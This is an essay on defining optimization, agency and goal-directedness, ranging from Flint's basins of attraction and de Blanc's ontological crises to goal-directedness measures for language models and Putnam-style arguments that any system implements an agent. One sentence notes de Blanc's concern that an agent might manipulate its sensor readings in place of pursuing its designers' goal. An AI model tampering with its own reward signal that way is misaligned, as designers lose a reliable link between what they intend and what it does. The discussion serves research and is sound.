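In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) tries to define optimization without first separating an agent from its environment. On this account, an optimizing system is a physically closed system that tends to move from any state in a large set, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. Builders sealed in a chamber with materials and a blueprint qualify, because they will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. A tree in a sealed plot also qualifies, because it can sprout a new trunk after being cut down. Colliding billiard balls do not qualify, because moving one changes where they come to rest.

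Flint applies the definition to two puzzles from the AI researcher Daniel Filan. A bottle cap confines water to a small region, but it does not bring back a molecule already outside, so the capped bottle is not an optimizing system. A liver helps its owner earn money, yet it seems absurd to call it an optimizer of income. Flint replies that the person and the economy together are an optimizing system, and that such a system need not contain a single part that does the optimizing. A robot that moves a vase does contain such a part, and changing a few of its memory cells can give it a new target. Giving a tree a new target, such as differently shaped leaves, would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once.

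Taken literally, the definition conflicts with Liouville's theorem. Flint's simplest example is a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. A one-kilogram ball that descends one metre and stops releases about 10 joules of heat. At room temperature, this multiplies the number of microscopic states available to the valley by about e to the power of 2.4 × 10²¹. If we count complete physical states, those with the ball at the bottom make up nearly the whole basin. Flint says the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system for the same reason, since nearly all of its possible states are close to maximum entropy. The ball meets the definition only if we count its positions and ignore the heat.

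Flint considers two amendments, an external power source and a time limit. An external power source can help if the exchange with the outside also carries entropy away, because states inside the system can then converge while states outside spread out. A time limit cannot help, since Liouville's theorem holds over any length of time. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* adds that "smaller" is unclear for infinite sets. A short interval around the right answer contains as many real numbers as the entire positive line, so we again need a base measure to compare their sizes.

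Flint describes a program that finds √2 by starting from a guess x and repeatedly subtracting 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2). It can still converge if someone disturbs it by overwriting the guess while it runs. The program reaches √2 from positive guesses up to about 15.8, but it reaches −√2 from negative guesses of the same size, stays at 0 if it starts there, and produces ever larger numbers from guesses beyond about 22.4. The basin therefore excludes some of the numbers the computer can store, although Flint includes them all.

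Flint measures robustness partly by the number of dimensions along which one can disturb a system, and this number depends on the variables. The program tolerates many changes to the guess but not a large increase in the step size, 0.001. If we instead describe its memory by the sum and difference of these two numbers, changing either while holding the other fixed alters the step size, so the program no longer tolerates large changes along either dimension. A reviewer of the essay points out that the clause about disturbances in Flint's definition is redundant, because a disturbed system that stays in its basin will still reach the target. Removing the clause leaves only the basin's shape to consider. A disturbance to a closed system also has to come from outside its boundary.

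Locating an optimizer inside the system requires a further assumption. Dovetail, a research group that studies optimization, uses the word "optimizer" only when the system's states have some notion of locality, so that one can attribute the optimization to a particular region.

### Thermostats and rooms

A feedback loop is hard to divide into a part that steers and a part that gets steered. Let T be a room's temperature, T₀ the temperature outdoors, and u the rate at which a heater warms the room, in degrees per hour. Suppose that

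dT/dt = u − 0.1(T − T₀) and du/dt = 0.01(20 − T).

The room loses heat to the outdoors, and the thermostat increases the heating whenever the room is below 20 degrees. If it is 10 degrees outside, the system settles at a room temperature of T = 20 and a heating level of u = 1. We can say the thermostat regulates the room, because the temperature returns to 20 after somebody airs the room. But we can also say the room regulates the thermostat, because if somebody turns the heating up to 3, the room warms, which makes the thermostat bring the heating back to 1.

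Changing the conditions helps to compare the two readings.

| Condition | Final temperature | Final heating rate | Heating equals heat loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees outside | 20 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 degrees outside | 20 | 2 | Yes |
| 10 degrees outside, dial set to 22 | 22 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 10 degrees outside, sensor disconnected, heating stuck at 1.5 | 25 | 1.5 | Yes |

If the room's target is for heating to equal heat loss, the room achieves it in all four cases, while the thermostat keeps the temperature at 20 in only two. Counting the changes under which each target is still met therefore favors the stranger reading, in which the room is the agent. Heating minus heat loss is an unusual variable to choose as a target, but so is the agreement between two switches, and the choice is consistent with the equations.

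Physical facts still give good reasons to prefer the ordinary reading. Heating equals heat loss for anything at a steady temperature, with or without a thermostat. But the target of 20 degrees disappears when someone disconnects the sensor, and it moves when someone turns the dial slightly. These facts take experiments to establish, and they show a link between the target and the thermostat that no observer has to invent.

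### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent may also change its own variables. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that understands classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls the agent's model its ontology and this situation an ontological crisis.

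De Blanc's proposed solution applies to models with finitely many hidden states. In these models, actions change the state and states produce sensor readings, both probabilistically. A map φ assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the expected utility of an old state drawn from that distribution.

De Blanc finds φ by pairing it with a map in the other direction and looking for the pair that best lets each model simulate the other. To test a pair, one translates a state of the new model into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. The pair's score is the sum of the relative entropies between these predictions, in both directions, for all actions and sensor readings.

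In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, de Blanc's program matched each end with its counterpart and divided the new middle square almost equally between the two old inner squares. The goal carries over as expected, with utility 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. But if we measure optimization by counting squares, reaching the goal counts as 2 bits in the old model and 2.3 in the new one.

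The example works because de Blanc holds the agent's actions and sensor readings fixed. If the labels "left" and "right" could also change between models, a mirror-image map would score just as well, and an agent using it would walk to the wrong end. Carrying the goal over to a new model therefore depends on the boundary between agent and environment. De Blanc leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors are replaced.

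Fixing the inputs and outputs is sometimes not enough to determine an agent's goal. Suppose both models include a coin in a sealed box that no action affects and no sensor detects. Swapping heads and tails changes nothing that the score depends on, so a goal that the coin should show heads might become a goal that it should show tails. As in Stoica's argument about Hamiltonians, we cannot use structure alone to choose between alternatives that a symmetry exchanges.

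One could avoid the crisis by defining goals in terms of sensor readings, as AIXI does. De Blanc objects that designers care about the world, and readings are only a proxy that an agent may manipulate. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggests giving the agent descriptions that it can match to objects in whatever model it learns. The goal then still refers to the world, but this works only if the learned model divides the world into objects that fit the descriptions.

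### Separating goals from planning

Choosing the variables does not determine the agent's goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) supposes that we know the environment and the agent's policy π, meaning what it would do in every situation. To explain the policy, we need a reward function R and a planner p, which turns reward functions into policies, such that p(R) = π. Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. The behavior of a mouse that always runs to the cheese therefore has several explanations.

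| What the mouse wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Cheese | It chooses the best action |
| To avoid cheese | It chooses the worst action |
| Nothing in particular | It runs toward cheese whatever the reward |

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify what a person values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the policy π can be used to compute it, so no pair can be much simpler than π. Degenerate pairs, such as a planner that always outputs π combined with a reward of zero, are among the simplest because they add only a few instructions to a program for π. A realistic account of a person's desires and biases contains more information than the policy and therefore needs a longer program. Reversing the signs in both the reward and the planner also adds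 very little length, so simplicity can hardly distinguish a person's values from their opposites.

Program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could give the right answer the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and limit their claims about simplicity to reasonable languages, a term with no agreed definition. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, for example about which choices count as mistakes. They note that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that they share such assumptions.

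The result concerns behaviour. Two machines with the same policy may compute it in different ways, so someone who can inspect them has evidence beyond the policy itself.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers measure how strongly a system pursues a given goal, so they don't have to find the goal first. MacDermott and colleagues define goal-directedness by how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it optimizes a given utility function than by guessing at random. They compare the system with a family of model policies, each as random as possible for the level of success it achieves. A mouse that must choose left or right to find cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if it always chooses correctly, 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time, and 0 if it moves at random.

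Multiplying the utility by any nonzero number, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. The multiplier can be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. The measure therefore has the sign ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, although MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a sign to mark performance worse than random.

The score depends on the variables. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so we would learn little by measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes. The score can be misleadingly low if a system pursues something nobody thought to measure. The list of actions matters too, because the uniform guess, which serves as a base measure over actions, gives every action on the list the same probability. Suppose we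 split "right" into two actions, leading with the left paw or with the right, but leave "left" as one. A mouse that always finds the cheese and uses each paw equally often now scores 0.75 instead of 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues tested an agent in a small grid. When they enlarged the goal region from one square to several, the best policy's score fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of steering. When they had the program search for the utility function that best explained the same behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed toward those squares in particular.

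Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure is objective, because it only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. Their best argument is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player may want to win or to win quickly. Experiments can separate some of these, for instance by swapping the cheese, but there are always finer descriptions that no experiment has yet tested.

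Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples is less convincing. They imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, and object that random behaviour is then also optimal. But if every choice has the same utility, the only model policy is the random one, and MacDermott and colleagues' definition sensibly gives a score of zero. As with frame-dependent agency, Rajcic and Søgaard show that the result is relative to a model, which is weaker than showing that any model will do.

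*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate goals from ability. It compares a model's performance on a task with what the model could achieve by fully using its measured capabilities. A score of 0 means random performance, and 1 means full use of those capabilities. In a task of building a tower from blocks, a model that is poor at measuring can therefore score 1 without building the best possible tower. The score also depends on the quantity used to define success. Suppose random performance gives a tower of height 2, full use of the model's capabilities gives 10, and the model builds one of height 6. The model scores 1/2 if success is defined by height, but 1/3 if it is defined by height squared.

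Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether some changes of description matter. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids with walls to a goal square, and measured how often its moves were optimal. They then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or exchanged the start and the goal. The optimal policy changes along with the grid, so any difference in the score would have come from the model. They found no statistically significant difference. But all these changes keep neighbouring squares adjacent, so the test doesn't show whether the model would do equally well if it received the grid as a list of coordinates.

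A useless key had more influence. When Arghal and colleagues placed one in grids without a door, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. They treat this as a distraction from the goal, but it could also be described as a weak preference for keys. The moves alone don't show whether the model was making a mistake or pursuing a second goal.

Arghal and colleagues therefore also trained probes, small programs that try to read particular information from a network's internal activity, to recover the model's representation of its own position and the goal's. The probes recovered a coarse map, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. This kind of evidence can sometimes separate errors from aims, because a wrong move may be correct according to the model's mistaken map. But researchers must choose in advance what a probe is trained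 to detect, so a probe trained to find the goal square cannot reveal a target that nobody has thought of.

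## Whether an agent can be read into any system

Someone free to choose the variables might find an agent in something nobody regards as one, such as a crystal or a rock. If this worked for every system, calling one an agent would give no information about it.

### The argument from matching spectra

Up to a change of basis, as Cotler and colleagues point out, Hamiltonians differ only in their spectra. This suggests the following argument:

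1. A finite quantum world contains a robot. In some factorization of that world, a few factors are the robot and the rest are its surroundings.
2. A sealed crystal has a Hamiltonian with the same spectrum, and each energy occurs the same number of times in both systems.
3. Some unitary transformation therefore turns one Hamiltonian into the other, by sending each energy eigenstate of the robot's world to an eigenstate of the crystal with the same energy.
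4. This transformation carries the factorization over too. In the new factorization, the crystal's parts interact exactly as the robot and its surroundings do.
5. The transformation can also send the present state of the robot's world to the present state of the crystal.
6. Whether a system contains an agent depends only on the states of its parts and how they interact, in some factorization.
7. The crystal therefore contains a robot.

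The transformation exists only if the crystal's actual spectrum and state match the robot's, and most crystals do not match. Two Hamiltonians chosen at random have different energies, so no unitary turns one into the other. Even if the energies match, the states may not, because a transformation that matches the Hamiltonians can change the phases of a state's components but not the probability of any energy. For example, a crystal in its lowest-energy state never changes in any fixed factorization, so it cannot be a working robot.

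An approximate match is easier to find. If corresponding energies differ by at most δ, the two evolutions differ after a time t by at most δt/ħ. To follow the robot for one second with an error below 1%, the energies must agree to within about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ electronvolts. The energy levels of a visible crystal are far closer together than that. If the robot's world is much smaller than the crystal, we could probably find a set of the crystal's levels that matches well enough. The crystal's state would also have to involve only those levels, with the right probabilities. Mismatched spectra therefore rule out fewer such readings in large systems than in small ones.

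In the classical version, cycle lengths replace energies. A reversible rule on finitely many states divides those states into cycles. If two such rules have the same number of cycles of each length, each is a relabelling of the other, because we can pair cycles of equal length, choose a starting state in each, and match the states step by step.

Consider a machine with a memory bit m and a world bit w. At each step, m flips if w is 1, and w takes the old value of m, so the memory both reads the world and writes to it. Compare this with a wheel that turns from A to B to C and back to A, unless it is jammed.

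| Wheel | m | w | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | B |
| B | 1 | 0 | C |
| C | 1 | 1 | A |
| Jammed | 0 | 0 | Jammed |

With these labels, the wheel follows the machine's rule exactly. A wheel with four working positions could not follow it, because the wheel would have one cycle of length four, while the rule has cycles of lengths three and one. Such a match is rare for large systems. A random reversible rule on N states has the same cycle lengths as a given rule with probability at most 1/(N − 1). For a system of 100 bits, that is less than one in 10³⁰.

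### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that an ordinary rock implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the construction and replies to it. A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each. Suppose the automaton alternates between A and B. According to Putnam, a rock never returns to exactly the same physical state, because radiation from its changing surroundings keeps affecting it. Its history from 12:00 to 12:07 therefore divides into seven one-minute stages with no states in common. If "A" means any state from the odd-numbered minutes and "B" any state from the even-numbered ones, the rock goes through ABABABA. The same method works for any other sequence. The argument implies that a rock has a mind if having one only requires implementing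 the right automaton.

Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched only one run of the machine. To implement the machine, a system must make the right transition for every line of the machine's table, including lines the run never used, no matter how the system got into a given state. Putnam's labelling doesn't ensure that the rock's next state would still have been the right one if somebody had warmed it at 12:03.

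This demand is easy to meet. Chalmers shows that any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. The clock goes reliably through a sequence of states, and each dial setting gives a separate sequence, which we can label as the automaton's run from a different starting state. To implement automata with inputs, the object also needs a record of every input it has received. For example, a device that always prints 0, with such a record and a dial attached, implements an automaton that tests whether a number is prime and prints 0 in either case.

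Chalmers therefore requires the states to have internal structure. In his combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of components, and each component must occupy its own region of the physical system. A counterfeit of a three-component machine would have to store a record of all three components in every region. It would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers thinks that such counterfeits, though impossibly large, still show that the definition needs another condition. He suggests that a uniform mechanism might have to underlie each transition, but leaves the details open.

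Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, namely that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. This may trouble someone who thinks that a mind's present experience depends only on what is actually happening in it, but it is less of a problem for theories of agency. On Kenton and colleagues' account, for example, whether something is an agent depends on how it would have behaved if its actions had affected the world differently, and a trace contains no information about that.

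### When the components are open to choice

The wheel meets Chalmers's demand about counterfactuals, because it would go from B to C however it got to B. Its two components, m and w, can vary independently, because every combination of their values is a state of the wheel, and the wheel does not grow. It fails only the condition that each component have its own region, because m and w both depend on the position of the whole wheel. The same is true of the crystal in general. So once somebody may choose the components, Chalmers's reply depends entirely on the condition about regions.

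Chalmers shows that without this condition, anything that implements a machine with structureless states also implements the corresponding machine with structured ones. But he worries that the condition is too strict, because a computer with virtual memory may keep moving a component to wherever there is free space. It would also exclude the qubit stored in the exchange interactions of three electrons and the program whose memory is split between two servers, both of which are useful machines.

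Chalmers suggests a definition in two stages. First, the physical system would implement a complicated machine region by region. Second, a purely mathematical relation would connect that machine to the simpler one. This definition would handle virtual memory, but we would then have to say which mathematical relations are acceptable, because if all of them were, the wheel would qualify again.

Someone who accepts space as given can still use regions of space to exclude most far-fetched agents, but a Hilbert space fundamentalist cannot, because regions are among the things the factorization is supposed to provide.

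### One computation read as another

Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, applies relabelling to ordinary computers. Suppose a program keeps its input in memory and has a clock that never repeats a value. Histories that start from different inputs then never share a state. We can exchange any two of them from start to finish, and the result still obeys the computer's rule. Under another labelling, the final state for one input is therefore also the final state for any other input.

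Stoica's example is a program that checks whether three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and one 25-cent coin are divided fairly into two piles. The program puts all the coins in one pile and finds a difference of 60 cents between that pile and the empty one. We can read this as a check of a different division by applying a decoder to the result. For the division that moves the 25-cent coin and one 5-cent coin to the other pile, the decoder subtracts twice 30 cents and gets 0, which shows that this division is fair. Each of the 64 ways to assign the coins to two piles has its own decoder.

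Stoica concludes that a computer has no unambiguous thoughts, even about a number, because no labelling is more real than the others. But the decoder uses the values of the coins and does the subtraction that determines the answer. Stoica anticipates the objection that decoding amounts to undoing the calculation and repeating it with a different input. He replies that the decoder works in a single step, but this step still includes the arithmetic. He also notes that the method doesn't make hard problems easier, since reading all the answers requires a separate decoder for each.

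Even if we accept every decoder, switching between them changes only the data, not the computer's rule. This could make it ambiguous what an AI system is thinking about, but it cannot turn a program that checks coins into one that plans a journey.

### Observers who know nothing

*Are observers reducible to structures?* (Stoica, 2023) extends the argument to people. *Sentient observers and the ontology of spacetime* (Stoica, 2024) defines an observer-like structure as a state that looks in some basis just as an observer looks in the ordinary position basis. Suppose somebody remembers that there is a red apple on the kitchen table. *What makes you an observer?* (Stoica, 2025) argues that we can choose other operators to represent positions, without changing the form of the laws, so that the same state describes a person with the same memory and a green apple. If structure were all there is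 to an observer, each of these people would be an observer. Stoica argues that every possible environment is equally common among the alternatives, so a memory would be no more reliable than a guess. Since people do know things about the world, Stoica infers that only the structures in one parametrization are observers, and that they are distinguished by something besides structure, which Stoica identifies with sentience.

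The claim that every environment is equally common is too strong. Stoica says the theorem also holds in classical physics, but the wheel is a counterexample. Three labellings give the turning wheel the machine's rule, and they label its present position 01, 10 and 11 respectively. If the memory is 1, the world may be 0 or 1, so the memory is uninformative, as Stoica predicts. But if the memory is 0, the world is always 1. Relabellings that preserve the rule can only move a state around its own cycle or to another cycle of the same length, and the memory and the world may be correlated across the states on those cycles. Likewise, in quantum theory, relabellings that preserve the Hamiltonian cannot change the probability of any energy.

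In a finite quantum system, these relabellings are also closely related to the passage of time, because for almost every list of energies the system eventually comes as close as we like to every combination of phases. Each of Stoica's alternative observers then matches, to any accuracy, an observer at some other moment in the same history. Weighting the alternatives equally therefore means weighting all the moments of an endless history equally. In such a history, chance fluctuations may produce many more observers with false memories than ordinary processes produce with true ones. Physicists call these fluctuations Boltzmann brains, and Stoica discusses them as a reason reliable memories require a special initial state.

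One can avoid Stoica's conclusion by denying that all relabellings count equally. Stoica objects that calling some operators more fundamental is as arbitrary as preferring the numbers 2 and 3 to 5 and 6, since all the operators exist together. Stoica also says that neither theory nor shared experiments seem to reveal which structures are sentient, so sentience is not a usable criterion either. An engineer who wants to know whether a machine contains an agent needs a restriction that somebody can check.

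### Limiting the complexity of the mapping

One restriction is to accept only simple mappings. A system of 20 bits has about a million states, and specifying an arbitrary relabelling of them takes about 19.5 million bits. If a robot's program is a few thousand bits long, a mapping of that size could easily contain the whole program. Limiting the length of the mapping excludes nearly all such mappings, including Putnam's when the sequence he fits is long and irregular. The limit still allows a mapping that decrypts an encrypted program with a short key, whether or not anyone has the key.

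The result depends on the language, as it does with Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of simplicity. The agreement variable c needs a definition in a language with words for the switches a and b, whereas a needs one if the language has words for b and c instead. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions differ by at most the length of a translator from one language to the other. If the translator is longer than the limit, though, the choice of language can decide which agents exist.

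A limit on a decoder's length is also different from a limit on its computing time. Any of Stoica's decoders can be described briefly as running the program backwards, changing the input, and running it forwards again. A limit on length therefore admits them, but a limit on computing time can exclude them if the program runs for long enough. The same distinction matters when researchers train a probe on a neural network, because a probe that can do a long calculation may compute a plan itself instead of reading it from the network's activity.

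In quantum theory, a natural measure of the distance between two TPSs is the number of one- and two-qubit operations needed to turn one into the other. Each operation has at most 15 adjustable parameters, apart from an overall phase, and specifying a TPS for 20 qubits takes about 1.1 × 10¹² parameters. Almost every alternative is therefore at least 73 billion operations away. But counting these operations requires a set of qubits to start from, so the measure can exclude a far-fetched agent only once we have chosen a reference TPS on other grounds.

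### Requiring better predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating something as an agent if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. This excludes Putnam's rock. Somebody has to label each minute of the rock's history after seeing it, so the labels add no information and can't be used to predict what the rock will do next. A chess program qualifies because a player who assumes that it wants to win can predict that it will make a strong move, without knowing anything about its circuits.

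The matching crystal is a harder case. Once we have the right transformation, we can predict the crystal's new variables from the robot's goals. But finding the transformation generally requires knowing the crystal's energy eigenstates, which are already enough to predict what it will do. Whether treating the crystal as a robot helps therefore depends on whether we count the work of finding the transformation.

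A predictive test also requires a choice of what to predict. The robot's goals may help predict whether a virtual box will move, but using them to predict whether the crystal will crack would require a difficult translation. The test also requires a choice of predictor. Someone with unlimited computing power could predict a person's movements from physics alone and would gain nothing by attributing beliefs, yet people are agents if anything is. The test is useful only for predictors with limited resources, and they may differ in what they can calculate.

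### Requiring interaction

We could also require an agent to be able to interact with us. Putnam accepted that we cannot assign inputs and outputs as freely as internal states, and he claimed only that a system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with the same behaviour. Requiring interaction excludes the rock, which cannot answer questions, but it leaves a system's interior undetermined, as with the device that always prints 0. The summary of a 2009 article on such arguments in Godfrey-Smith's *Online Papers* presents the dilemma that a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour.

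Even a system's behaviour depends on what we count as the interface. Stoica imagines a server that checks encrypted divisions of coins. If 64 clients, each using a different key, happen to send the same encrypted request, the server does one calculation, and each client reads the answer to a different question. Stoica takes this as proof that a user interface doesn't determine what a computer is doing. But each client's program finishes the calculation with its own decoder, so the system does 64 different calculations if we count those programs as part of it, and one if we count them as part of the users. According to Stoica, Godfrey-Smith argued that a suitable interface could turn any sufficiently complex system into one that computes what a conscious person computes. The more of the computation the interface does, the less reason we have to attribute the result to the system behind it.

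Requiring actual interaction would also exclude too much. Chalmers points out that the mental state of a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed would still respond if something stimulated the optic nerve or visual cortex. We would similarly say that a robot in a locked room is an agent, because somebody could open the door. But if possible interaction is enough, the crystal meets the requirement too, because someone could in principle build a device that translates between our signals and its hidden variables. For a typical factorization of 20 qubits, the device would need those 73 billion operations, so excluding the crystal again requires a limit on complexity.

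For practical purposes, we can measure that complexity relative to the parts we can already observe and control. Engineers who ask whether a machine contains an agent usually want to know what it might do to people and their surroundings, so they have good reason to start from the machine's ordinary sensors, motors and memory cells, and to demand more evidence the further a proposed agent's variables are from those. An observer with very different instruments would have to start elsewhere, and might find agents we would miss.
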